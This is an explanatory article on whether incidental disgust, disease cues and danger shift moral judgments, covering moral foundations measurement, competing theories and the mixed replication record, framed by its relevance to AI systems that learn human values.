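# Whether disgust, disease and danger change people's moral judgments, and what a system that learns human values should make of it

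## Moral intuitions, moral foundations and how a shift in them is measured

Moral psychology is the study of how people come to judge acts, and one another, as right or wrong. Since the early 2000s, researchers in the field have asked whether those judgments depend partly on things that have no bearing on the act, such as a bad smell, a reminder of infectious disease or a recent terrorist attack. Suppose someone in a clean room reads a short story about a man who finds a wallet and keeps the cash, and rates the act 70 out of 100 for wrongness. In a foul-smelling room, the same reader would have rated it 75. Every rating is made in some setting, so we need an argument for counting 70 rather than 75 as that person's view, even though the smell has no bearing on the act.

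The answer matters when building a value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from their judgments, choices or feedback. If the system is given the 75 with no record of the smell, it will overestimate how much the reader minds the act, relative to the clean-room standard.

### Intuitions and foundations

A moral intuition is a quick judgment that something is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the field until about 1990, thought that moral judgment came mainly from deliberation. In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that intuitions, including moral emotions, come first and cause the judgment, and that reasoning mostly follows to justify it. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, call this disagreement arguably the major theoretical debate in the field. If Haidt is right,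 people could plausibly confuse an unrelated feeling with an intuition, which is largely why experiments with bad smells attracted so much attention.

In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar (2013) offer a rule of thumb for identifying moral judgments: they nearly always come with the belief that someone deserves reward or punishment, even if the punishment is only gossip. For example, someone who merely dislikes smoking doesn't smoke, while someone who thinks it immoral also thinks that others may reproach smokers in public and that the state should tax cigarettes heavily.

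Moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, sorts moral intuitions by what they are about. In its original form it has five kinds of concern:

- care: sparing other people physical and emotional harm
- fairness: treating people justly and not cheating them
- loyalty: standing by one's own group, especially against rivals
- authority: deferring to legitimate authorities and keeping up traditions
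- purity: avoiding contamination of the body or the spirit

Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they centre on how individuals are treated. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding foundations because they are said to hold groups together. People differ in how much each foundation counts in their moral judgments, and many studies of disease and danger try to track this quantity, called the foundation weight.

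The theory's best-known finding is that American liberals give slightly more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and much less to loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people and added data from 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where researchers had collected much of the early data. The basic difference held up, but it varied between countries and between White and Black respondents. The website data seemed to exaggerate it, possibly because of who chooses to visit such a site.

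In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues have since split fairness into equality, the concern that people get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that people get what their merit or contribution earns them. Skurka, Winett and colleagues (2020), in *All Things Being Equal*, had already found in a national US sample that proportionality was distinct from the original five foundations. Across the 19 countries of the main study by Atari and colleagues, people's scores on equality and proportionality correlated at only .21 on average, and at about zero in Belgium. Equality is also stronger on the political left and proportionality on the right. A single fairness score can therefore stay the same when equality and proportionality change in opposite directions.

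The same study gives only limited support for dividing the foundations into individualizing and binding. The foundations fall into roughly these two clusters in American data, but they formed a single cluster in 16 of the other 19 countries. "Binding" is therefore a convenient label for much American research, but it may not refer to a single thing that could rise or fall in Egypt or Japan.

### From answers to a score

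Most of the older studies used Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008). In its first part respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One of the purity items reads "Whether or not someone did something disgusting". In the second part they agree or disagree, again from 0 to 5, with statements such as the claim that chastity is a valuable virtue. Each foundation has six items, and the score is their sum. Someone who answers the purity items with 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 2 gets 13 out of 30, close to the average of 12.6 for politically moderate Americans. (The same moderates average 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty and 16.5 on authority.)

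Two of those six purity items mention disgust. If a bad smell leads this respondent to answer each of them one point higher and the other four as before, the purity score rises from 13 to 15. We can't tell from the total whether the person has come to care more about purity or the smell has just made the word "disgusting" more vivid. The revised questionnaire by Atari and colleagues is less prone to this problem because none of its purity items contains that word. It has 36 statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue", and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. The score for a foundation is the average of its six answers.

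To measure a shift, researchers give the same people the questionnaire twice and subtract, or give it once to two groups in different conditions. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement* (2021) used the first method, comparing answers from before the pandemic with answers from its first months. With either method, if the six items for a foundation don't correlate well with one another, the score is noisy, which hides a small real shift. Researchers hope for at least .70 on the usual index of internal consistency, but the original care and fairness items scored .66 and .64 in the first sample that Atari and colleagues collected. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021) adds that existing statistical models of how the original items group together fit the data poorly.

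The revised items are more consistent, but people in different countries respond to the purity items differently enough that Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing national averages. This weakens evidence that compares purity scores between countries with high and low levels of infectious disease. It matters less for a study that follows the same people over time.

### Why wrongness ratings can move when foundation scores do not

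In the other usual measure, as in the wallet example, participants read short stories and rate how wrong each person's act is. When Landy and Goodwin pooled the disgust experiments, they also accepted recommended punishments, assessments of character and punishment handed out in economic games as measures.

It would be convenient if ratings and questionnaire scores were two readings of one quantity. They aren't, and a toy model makes the reason easier to see. Write the wrongness rating of an act $a$ as

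$$R(a) = b + \sum_f w_f \, x_f(a)$$

where $x_f(a)$ is how badly the act violates foundation $f$, $w_f$ is the person's weight on that foundation, and $b$ is how harsh the person happens to be feeling in general. Real judgment is surely messier than this. Still, suppose the smell adds 5 to $b$. Every rating goes up by 5, including the rating of the man with the wallet, while the weights stay where they were, and a questionnaire that measured only the weights would show nothing. Now suppose instead that a disease scare raises the weight on purity. The purity score goes up, but the rating of the wallet story doesn't, because keeping a stranger's cash has little to do with purity.

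The two measures can also disagree because a questionnaire relies on people's own account of which principles matter to them, and that account can be wrong. Someone may rate loyalty as extremely relevant and then see little wrong with a colleague badmouthing the company. So a shift in wrongness ratings in an experiment is only weak evidence that foundation weights would shift too. Likewise, if a survey finds steady foundation scores, the same people may still have been judging particular acts more harshly that month.

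### Incidental disgust and three hypotheses about it

Integral disgust is disgust at the act being judged, such as what a reader feels at a story about a man who has sex with a dead chicken. Incidental disgust comes from something unrelated to the act, such as a bad smell in the room. The same distinction applies to other emotions. Someone reading about a mugging may feel integral anger at the mugger, or incidental anger about a parking ticket.

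Landy and Goodwin explain that experimenters like to use disgust because they can provoke it, for example with rotting food, without suggesting that anybody has broken a rule. Anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has done something wrong, so making people angry may also make them think about wrongdoing. If disgust at something like rotting food changes moral judgments, the feeling alone seems to be the cause.

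Three different claims about disgust and morality tend to run together in discussion. The wallet story helps to separate them.

- The elicitation hypothesis is that judging an act wrong makes people feel disgusted. It gives no reason to expect the smell to matter, so the rating should be 70 in both rooms.
- The amplification hypothesis is that incidental disgust makes judgments of wrongdoing harsher. The wallet story goes from 70 to 75, while a story about a man who eats lunch at eleven stays at 0.
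- The moralization hypothesis is that disgust alone can make a neutral act seem wrong. Now the early lunch gets a 5 as well.

Avramova and Inbar draw the same distinctions for emotions in general. They note that, on the amplification view, an angry person might judge tax cheats, but not poor dancers, more harshly. They regard elicitation as the least controversial claim and moralization as the most interesting and least supported.

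Elicitation makes correlations between disgust and moral judgment hard to interpret. Some surveys find that people with high trait disgust sensitivity, meaning those who are easily disgusted in general, also judge more harshly. Disgust may have amplified their judgments over a lifetime. But Landy and Goodwin point out that the influence could equally run the other way. A severe person might pay more attention to unwashed strangers and dog mess on the pavement, and so spend more of the day disgusted. Political conservatism might also contribute to both. Only an experiment that induces incidental disgust in randomly chosen participants can rule out these alternatives, so the discussion that follows relies mostly on such experiments.

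### Effect size, power and replication

Five points on a 100-point scale may be a lot or a little, depending on how much people disagree anyway. The standard measure of effect size, $d$, takes this into account by dividing the difference between two group means by their common standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{disgust}} - M_{\text{control}}}{SD}$$

Some papers report $g$, which is $d$ with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 14, the move from 70 to 75 is a $d$ of 0.36, and a $d$ of 0.11 is about 1.5 points. With a $d$ of 0.11, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group gives a harsher rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

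Most disgust experiments put different people in the disgust and control conditions, so they don't show how much any one person's rating changed. An average shift of 1.5 points could mean that everyone's rating moved by 1.5, or that one person in ten moved by 15 and the rest didn't change. The group means are the same in both cases, although the cases are quite different for a system that learns human values.

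Detecting a small effect requires a large study. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. That takes about 63 people per group if $d$ is 0.5, and about 1,300 if $d$ is 0.11. With 40 people per group and a true $d$ of 0.11, power is only around 8%. In a study of that size, a difference is significant only if the observed $d$ is roughly 0.45 or more, so any study that finds a significant effect will overestimate it at least fourfold.

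This does more harm because unsuccessful studies often go unpublished. Positive results are published more often than null results, a tendency called publication bias, so the average of published studies tends to overstate the effect. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, has the same problem unless it includes unpublished data or corrects for the missing results.

The other remedy is to repeat the study. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, usually with more people. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by another method, such as using a bitter drink instead of a smell. Conceptual replications help show how far an effect extends, but they are poor at catching a false one, because researchers can count a positive result with the drink as support for the smell study and attribute a negative result to the change of method. Much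 of the disgust literature grew this way, through studies that used hypnosis, smells, film clips and dirty desks.

*Many labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) retested 28 published psychology findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples, staying close to the original procedures and using protocols that outside reviewers had approved beforehand. The median $d$ was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. One of the 28 findings was the political difference in moral foundations, which held up well by the project's standards. The right rated the binding foundations as more relevant than the left did, with a $d$ of 0.52 in the original study and 0.29 in the replication. The left's greater concern with the individualizing foundations shrank from 0.43 to 0.27.

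## Theories of how disgust and danger could change moral judgment

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for how the foul smell in the room could lead to the extra five points on the wallet story. These theories differ on which cues should have an effect, which moral foundations they should affect, and whether the effect should persist once the reader notices the smell. An experiment can therefore favour one theory over another even when both allow for some effect.

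### Mistaking a feeling for a reaction to the act

The simplest theory is that people mistake the source of a feeling. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recall that the idea began when Schwarz noticed that his life looked better on some days than on others, although nothing important had changed. Their theory, feelings as information, is that people often judge a thing by asking themselves, usually wordlessly, how they feel about it. They notice the feeling more readily than its source, and they assume it is about whatever they are attending to. So if the smell disgusts a reader who is thinking about the man with the wallet, the reader takes the disgust as a reaction to the man.

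In the original experiment, students sat in a soundproofed room and wrote about a happy or sad event, which put them in a happy or sad mood. Some had heard beforehand that the room made people tense and depressed, others had heard that it made people elated, and a control group had heard nothing. They then rated their satisfaction with life. Sad students gave lower ratings, but the difference was much smaller if they had heard that the room made people tense and depressed. In a follow-up, an interviewer phoned students on sunny or rainy days. Students were less satisfied with their lives when it rained, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. The phone study is now a better illustration of the idea than evidence for it, because in 2013 Lucas and Lawless looked at more than a million Americans and found that weather did not reliably affect how satisfied they said they were.

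The theory's distinctive prediction is that the effect disappears when people notice the source of their feeling. Schwarz (2010) adds in *Feelings-as-Information Theory* that noticing the source can reverse the effect, because people with little other information tend to overcorrect. A reader who realises that the room stinks might go back to 70 or overshoot to 67. Naming the emotion can be enough to cancel the effect, because looking for the right word prompts people to look for the cause. An experimenter who checks that the smell has worked by asking "How disgusted do you feel?" before presenting the wallet story may therefore remove the effect under study.

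Schwarz also argues that moods spread to unrelated judgments more easily than emotions do, because an emotion such as anger is about something specific and a bad mood is not. Disgust fits this account awkwardly, since a stench has a fairly obvious source. Defenders of the theory can also explain almost any null result by saying that the smell was either too weak or too noticeable. Landy and Goodwin report that Simone Schnall and colleagues reasoned this way when plunging an arm into a gooey substance failed to make participants harsher. A fairer test would tell a random half of the participants about the smell and see whether the effect disappears only in that half.

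This mechanism isn't specific to morality, so the same disgust should also lower ratings of a painting or a job applicant. Disgust should also have more effect when people are hurried or know little about the case. Van Dijke, van Houwelingen and colleagues make the related prediction that disgust should affect judgments of distant wrongs, such as a politician's corruption, more than judgments of near ones, such as a spouse's cheating.

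Danger is harder to account for because it can provoke different emotions, which carry different information. Fear signals that something bad may happen, while anger signals that somebody is to blame. Schwarz cites a national survey taken soon after the September 11, 2001 attacks, in which people led to focus on their fear gave higher estimates of risk than people led to focus on their anger.

### Where disgust comes from

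If any unpleasant feeling can affect a moral judgment, disgust's effect needs no explanation of its own. Theories about the origin of disgust matter because they give reasons to expect that it will affect judgments of some acts more than others, and that some ways of inducing it will have larger effects.

According to the oral rejection theory of Paul Rozin, Haidt and colleagues, disgust began as distaste. Bitterness is a sign of plant poisons, and newborn babies respond to it with a gape that pushes the food out, as do rats in a similar way. Over time, the theory goes, this response extended to faeces, insects and wounds, then to reminders that humans are animals, and finally to people who behave immorally. If the theory is right, bad tastes and smells should be the most effective disgust cues for changing moral judgments.

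Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013), in *Disgust*, object to the stage in which reminders that humans are animals become disgusting. Breathing and sleeping are as animal as anything humans do, and nobody finds them disgusting. Many other species also avoid corpses, presumably because of microbes rather than any worry about mortality. According to the rival theory, pathogen avoidance, disgust evolved to keep people away from sources of infection. Curtis and de Barra (2018), in *The structure and function of pathogen disgust*, describe an emerging consensus behind this theory. Disgust would then extend to moral matters partly by association. Landy and Goodwin give the example of necrophilia, which brings to mind contact with a diseased corpse even when nobody could catch anything.

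Since infection spreads by contact, this theory predicts that smell and touch will affect moral judgment more than taste will. An experiment using smell can't distinguish the two theories, because both predict an effect. A bitter but clean drink comes closer to distinguishing them, because it suggests poison rather than infection.

### The behavioural immune system

In *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment*, Inbar and Pizarro argue that evolution tied moral judgment to disgust, rather than to older aversions such as those to loud noise or extreme heat, because disgust also keeps people away from other people. They build on the idea of a behavioural immune system, which is Mark Schaller and colleagues' term for psychological defences that reduce contact with infection before the body has to fight it.

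Germs are invisible, so the system has to rely on loose signs of infection, such as a rash, a cough or almost any marked departure from normal appearance. This would explain why people who worry about disease also tend to have more negative attitudes towards obese people, who aren't contagious. These signs trigger disgust, which leads to avoidance. Unfamiliar habits to do with food, washing or sex can trigger the same response, as can strangers, who may carry infections that are new to the group. Sticking to local customs further limits exposure, even if nobody knows why the customs are safe.

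This theory predicts a much narrower pattern than feelings as information does. Signs of infection should raise the weight on purity, and plausibly on loyalty and authority, because those two involve outsiders and tradition. The wallet story should stay at 70. Noticing the cue probably shouldn't cancel the response. People report disgust at fudge shaped like faeces even when they know it is fudge. This suggests that the response doesn't depend on a belief about infection, though extending the result to moral judgments is a stretch.

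Researchers disagree about how far disgust extends beyond infection. In *How Disgust Affects Social Judgments*, Inbar and Pizarro (2021) contrast the pathogen-avoidance account with an "extended disgust" account, on which disgust deals with a much broader range of threats. They had argued for the narrow version in *Pollution and Purity*, where they held that moral disgust is mostly about food, sex and outsiders. The narrow version has difficulty explaining disgust at unfair treatment. When players in an economic game were offered a split that gave them $1 and the other player $9, they reported disgust and showed it in their faces.

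### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Error management theory explains why a defence that reacts to harmless strangers might not be badly designed. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* that when one kind of mistake has repeatedly done more harm than the other, natural selection favours making the less harmful mistake more often.

Let $p$ be the probability of danger, given everything the person can see. Responding is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C(\text{false alarm})$. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is $p\,C(\text{miss})$. Responding is cheaper when

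$$(1-p)\,C(\text{false alarm}) < p\,C(\text{miss})$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C(\text{false alarm})}{C(\text{false alarm}) + C(\text{miss})}$$

A walker sees a long thin shape in the grass. If stepping back from a stick does 1 unit of harm and getting too close to a snake does 50, the walker should step back whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. Haselton and Nettle assume nine sticks for every snake, so the chance is 10% before the walker has looked properly, about five times the threshold. The walker should step back unless a closer look reveals details that are more than about five and a half times as likely on a stick as on a snake.

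Now suppose the walker meets 1,000 shapes, each with a 5% chance of being a snake. The walker loses 950 units by stepping back from all of them, one for each stick, and 2,500 by stepping back from none, 50 for each of the 50 snakes. Stepping back every time is therefore the better policy, even though 95% of the alarms are false. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety, which do little harm compared with the catastrophes they guard against. He adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without more misses. A torch, for example, would help the walker tell sticks from snakes.

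According to the formula, disease could change behaviour in two ways. An outbreak makes infection more common, so a rash that meant a 1% chance of contagion last year might mean 5% now, which is over the threshold. Or the disease may be deadlier, which makes a miss more harmful and so lowers the threshold. In both cases the person responds to signs they would previously have ignored.

Applying the formula to moral judgment requires further assumptions. The formula is about when to act, and the walker can step back while correctly believing that the shape is almost certainly a stick. McKay and Efferson emphasise this difference between biased behaviour and biased belief. They argue that the theory's new claim is that beliefs themselves become distorted, and that this claim depends on assuming people have a limited capacity to form accurate beliefs. During an outbreak, someone might stand further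 from a coughing stranger without thinking any worse of the stranger, and then neither wrongness ratings nor foundation scores would change.

A false alarm can also be worse than a miss. Publicly accusing an ally who turns out to be innocent might do far more harm than letting a small offence pass. If it does 50 times as much harm, the threshold for accusing becomes about a 98% chance of guilt. Error management therefore predicts caution about infection, but it predicts harsher moral judgment only where condemning somebody carries little risk.

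### Disgust as a guide to which rules to support

Tybur and colleagues suggest why people might lose little by condemning disgusting acts in particular. People live among others who punish rule-breakers, so everyone has an interest in which rules the group adopts. A rule against something you would never want to do doesn't stop you from doing anything you want to do. Disgust is a handy measure of what you would never want to do, so someone who is revolted by the idea of eating insects gives up nothing by supporting a ban on it. Disgust at an act thus influences whether people support a rule against it, along with considerations such as how many others agree and whether anyone could enforce the rule.

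Tybur and colleagues give a separate explanation for why people call theft or cheating disgusting, even though neither involves germs or sex. When bystanders split evenly over a dispute, the conflict drags on and each of them makes enemies. Condemning the same person as everyone else is safer, but people need a signal to coordinate. The disgusted face works well as a signal because observers across cultures recognise it quickly. On this account, whether people show disgust should depend on whether they have an audience, and they can show it without feeling nauseated. Haidt thinks that purity morality evolved because it binds groups together, whereas Tybur and colleagues' account requires only that it benefits individuals.

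The theory fits integral disgust better than incidental disgust, because my revulsion at eating insects is information about whether I'd want to eat them, while a stench in the room has no bearing on whether I'd want to keep a stranger's cash. Tybur and colleagues cite the early smell and hypnosis experiments as support, but to explain them, their theory must also assume that the mind fails to keep track of which act the disgust belongs to. That is close to the mechanism Schwarz and Clore had already proposed.

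### Danger and death

Two theories about threat don't involve disgust. In 2003 John Jost and colleagues argued that conservative beliefs, which they defined by resistance to change and acceptance of inequality, appeal to people partly because they ease uncertainty and fear. When an attack makes the world seem dangerous and unpredictable, people want order and security, so ideas that offer these become more attractive. Jost and colleagues wrote about political attitudes, but the natural extension to moral foundations is that danger should lead both liberals and conservatives to give more weight to loyalty and authority. People who know where their fear comes from should still show this shift, because they still want protection from what they fear.

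Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. According to the theory, people control their dread of death by believing in a cultural worldview, such as a religion or nationalism, that gives life meaning and will outlast them. Reminders of death should make them need that worldview more, so they defend it by judging those who violate it more harshly and those who uphold it more generously.

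The two theories make different predictions about liberals. Jost and colleagues' theory implies that a bombing should move someone who prizes tolerance above most things some way towards loyalty and deference, whereas under terror management theory a reminder of death could make the same person more committed to tolerance and harsher on bigots. Researchers can't distinguish the theories with a mostly conservative sample, because both predict that conservatives will move in the same direction.

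Terror management theory also predicts a delay between thinking about death and defending one's worldview. While people are consciously thinking about death, they tend to reassure themselves directly, for instance by recalling that they are healthy. They should defend their worldview later, after a distraction, when they are no longer focusing on death but the thought still comes to mind easily. A bad mood from an unpleasant film, by contrast, should fade during the delay.

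### The rationalist alternative

In all these theories, a feeling or a motive can change how someone judges an act. Edward Royzman, Justin Landy, Geoffrey Goodwin, Jared Piazza and others doubt that disgust changes moral judgment much. They argue that someone reading a story about an act works out whether it hurt or offended anyone, whether the person meant it and whether they caused the outcome, and bases the judgment on those beliefs. In their view, disgust is a response to blood, faeces or unusual sex in the story, and mainly accompanies the judgment rather than producing it.

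*What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition* (Piazza, Landy and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Tom wants his neighbour's new patio furniture ruined, and a dog either tears it up or defecates on it. In half of the versions, Tom trained his own dog to do this. In the other half, the neighbour's dog did it unprompted. Participants were angrier and blamed Tom more when he had trained the dog, but how "grossed out" they felt depended mostly on whether the dog had defecated. In a similar study, participants judged incest to be worse when the couple knew they were related, but were about equally disgusted either way.

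When researchers ask people to remember something that made them feel "disgust", they often recall cheating and lying, much as they do for "anger". When asked about being "grossed out", they recall vomit and dead bodies. A participant who calls tax fraud disgusting may only be expressing strong disapproval, so studies that use only the word "disgust" will find disgust in nearly every area of morality.

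Royzman and colleagues asked participants about spitting into a napkin at a dinner party, an act that seems gross but harmless. Whether participants thought the act negatively affected anyone predicted their moral judgments better than how grossed out they were. A defender of Haidt could reply that people who feel disgusted may look for a victim afterwards, since a correlation between perceived harm and condemnation doesn't show which came first. The patio experiment avoids this problem by varying Tom's responsibility at random, but it shows only that responsibility affects blame, which nobody disputes. Piazza and colleagues concede that researchers have no reliable way to show that an emotion evoked by the act itself came before the judgment.

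They also discuss a finding that fits their account less easily. Participants read obituaries, with no gross details, of people who had died by suicide or homicide. Those who were more easily disgusted in general, or who felt more disgust at the time, tended to condemn the suicides more strongly, but not the homicides.

They propose that disgust still plays a role in moral judgment as a concept. Knowing that other people would find an act disgusting is a reason to think it inconsiderate, whether or not one feels disgusted oneself. In an experiment with children, inducing disgust did not make unfamiliar acts seem wrong, but telling the children that the acts were disgusting did. The proposal would also explain why people don't condemn nose-picking when it is done in private.

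The rationalists can also explain some apparent effects of disgust in other ways. Landy and Piazza argue that people prone to strong feelings of many kinds make more extreme evaluations of many kinds, so the correlation between trait disgust sensitivity and harsh moral judgment isn't specific to disgust or morality. Landy and Goodwin note that participants in experiments may disapprove of a researcher who exposes them to a stench for no good reason, and that this disapproval may make their ratings harsher.

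This account still allows circumstances to matter. Coughing in a crowded lift is more dangerous during an epidemic, so someone who judges it more harshly then may have changed only a belief about harm. If a study of disease cues includes such acts, harsher judgments of them can't count as evidence for the influence of disgust or the behavioural immune system.

### Predictions

The table shows what each theory would lead us to expect. It leaves out error management because that is a rule for setting the sensitivity of any alarm. Several entries in the last column are extrapolations, since most of these theories were not designed to answer the question in that column.

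| Theory | Cues that should work | Judgments that should move | If the person notices the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings as information | Any unpleasant feeling whose source is easy to overlook | Evaluations of all kinds, moral or not | Effect disappears or reverses |
| Oral rejection | Bad tastes and smells | Purity most, possibly other wrongs | No clear prediction |
| Pathogen avoidance | Bad smells, contact with contaminated things | Acts involving food, sex or the body | No clear prediction |
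| Behavioural immune system | Signs of infection, news of an outbreak | Purity, plausibly loyalty and authority; not care or fairness | Effect probably persists |
| Rule support and coordination (Tybur and colleagues) | Disgust at the act itself; for displays of disgust, an audience | Support for rules against acts one wouldn't want to do | No clear prediction |
| Threat-driven conservatism | Physical danger, uncertainty | Loyalty and authority rise on the left and the right | Effect persists while the threat does |
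| Terror management | Reminders of death, followed by a delay | Whatever the person's own worldview prizes | Effect is weak while death is in mind and grows after a distraction |
| Rationalist account | Information about harm, intent or what others find offensive | Only acts that the information bears on | Little or no effect of incidental disgust to cancel |

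## Experiments that induce disgust before a moral judgment

*Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (Wheatley and Haidt, 2005) provided the first experimental evidence for the amplification hypothesis. Wheatley and Haidt wanted to change how readers felt about an act without changing any fact about it. They hypnotised 64 people who responded unusually well to hypnosis, and suggested that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word but would not remember why. The word was "take" for half of the participants and "often" for the others.

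Afterwards the participants read six stories, about second cousins who have sex, a man who eats his dead dog, a corrupt congressman, an ambulance-chasing lawyer, a shoplifter and a student who steals library books. Each story came in two versions, one for each disgust word. The congressman "will take bribes" in one version and "is often bribed" in the other, so the same story could disgust some readers and not others. Everyone read three stories that contained their own disgust word and three that didn't, and marked on a line how wrong each act was. The researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

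They analysed only the 45 people who had forgotten the suggestion. On average, these people rated an act 73.9 if the story contained their word and 64.7 if it didn't, a difference nearly twice the five-point shift in the wallet example. The difference was about 24 points for the cousins, 12 or 13 for the congressman, the lawyer and the shoplifter, and close to nothing for the dog and the library books. Bribery and shoplifting don't suggest infection, so if those increases are real, they fit feelings as information better than pathogen avoidance.

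A second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, found a much smaller difference, 73.4 against 69.6. The usual test gave a p-value of .09, above the conventional cutoff of .05. If the word had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time. The researchers also ran a test that is less affected by extreme answers, which gave a p-value below .05, but running two tests makes it more likely that a chance result will pass one of them. In both experiments, the researchers left out about a third of the people they had hypnotised. Neither experiment included another unpleasant feeling, such as sadness, so they can't show that disgust in particular was responsible.

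The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, schedules discussions and "tries to take" (or "often picks") topics that will interest both professors and students. Readers whose version lacked the disgust word rated his behavior 2.7 for wrongness, and readers whose version included it rated his behavior 14.0. Wheatley and Haidt had expected people to override their feelings in such a clear case, but some looked for a reason to condemn Dan, including one who wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something."

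This is the best-known evidence for the moralization hypothesis, but an average of 14 is near the "not at all morally wrong" end of the line. That average could also have come from four in five participants ignoring the feeling and the fifth rating Dan at about 60. The hypnotic disgust also struck while people were reading the sentence about Dan, so it was easier to mistake for a reaction to him than a constant smell would be. One participant who remembered the suggestion reported that the word still affected the ratings, which is not what feelings as information predicts.

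Most later experiments used only acts that were already wrong, so they couldn't test moralization. Jylkkä and colleagues tested it in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*. In their first experiment, 87 people judged neutral acts, and in their second, 510 people judged both neutral and wrong ones. Disgust had no detectable effect on judgments of either kind. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", gave substantial support to no effect. It can't exclude a tiny effect, but an 11-point rise like the one for Dan should have been easy to see with 510 people.

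### A smell, a dirty room, a memory and a film clip

In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan (2008) tried four ways of disgusting people that were more ordinary than hypnosis. The blog post *The Odor of Evil* (2008) describes the first. The researchers set up a table next to a rubbish bucket on the Stanford campus and asked passing students to fill in a questionnaire. The bucket was clean, lightly doused with fart spray or heavily doused with it. Students judged whether it was immoral to marry a first cousin, to have consensual sex with one, to drive a mile and a half to work instead of walking, and to release a documentary over the objections of immigrants who hadn't realised they were being filmed.

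In the other three experiments, participants worked in a filthy room, recalled a physically disgusting experience or watched a disgusting film clip. Schnall and colleagues reported harsher judgments in all four. The film experiment also included a sad clip, which had a different effect, so a bad mood in general doesn't seem to explain that result.

In the last three experiments, the effect depended on private body consciousness, which is how closely people attend to their bodily sensations. Disgust made people judge more harshly if they scored high on this trait. The feelings-as-information theory can explain this, because people who notice a queasy stomach are more likely to mistake it for a reaction to the moral question. But researchers who look for an effect in everyone and then in a subgroup have more chances of finding one by luck. Three experiments with the same pattern are more persuasive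 than one, though all three came from the same team.

*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies with 1,412 participants altogether. Disgust didn't make judgments harsher overall, and its effect didn't depend on how sensitive people were to their bodily states or, in the second study, on how accessible their moods were to them. The researchers concluded only that their data don't support large effects. The sample size matters because a moderator (a trait or circumstance that changes the size of an effect) is hard to detect. If half of the participants are attentive to their bodies, the researcher has to estimate the effect of disgust in each half and then compare the two estimates. Detecting a difference between those effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

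Schnall's group writes on its website, under *Emotions and Morality*, that other researchers have replicated and extended the original finding. One extension used a bitter drink.

### The bitter drink

In *A bad taste in the mouth* (2011), Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people two teaspoons of Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), berry punch or water. Participants believed the study was about how arm movements affect thinking, and the researchers dropped three who guessed the real purpose. Those who drank the bitters judged the six stories from the first hypnosis experiment much more harshly, with a $d$ of 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch.

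These effects are very large for two teaspoons of liquid, and the groups were very small. With 15 people drinking bitters and about 20 drinking water, a difference is significant only if the observed $d$ is roughly 0.7 or more, so any significant result would look large.

The study also became known for a political finding. The contrast between bitters and the other drinks had a $d$ of 2.21 among the 19 conservatives and 0.74 among about 25 liberals, where it was not significant. The review article *Moral judgment as information processing* summarises the effect as one that only conservatives showed, even though 0.74 is a sizeable estimate from a very small group and the study didn't report a test of whether conservatives and liberals differed.

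In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in 11 studies at eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. Supervised students ran the studies. They used the original stories, registered their plans in advance and submitted a video of a practice session so that reviewers could check the procedure. The team couldn't obtain the original distractor task or cover story, so it wrote its own versions from the published description.

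Participants found the bitters disgusting, so a mild drink doesn't explain why the replication failed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the bitters 5.84 for disgust, compared with 1.36 for water and 1.95 for punch. Yet the average wrongness ratings were similar across the three drinks and slightly higher after punch than after bitters: 70.65 for bitters, 68.94 for water and 71.29 for punch.

The table compares the two sets of results. The replication figures in the last column follow from test statistics that Ghelfi and colleagues report.

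| Comparison | Original $d$ | $d$ the original had a 33% chance of detecting | Replication $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitters against water | 1.09 | 0.53 | about 0.10 |
| Bitters against punch | 1.22 | 0.55 | about −0.05 |

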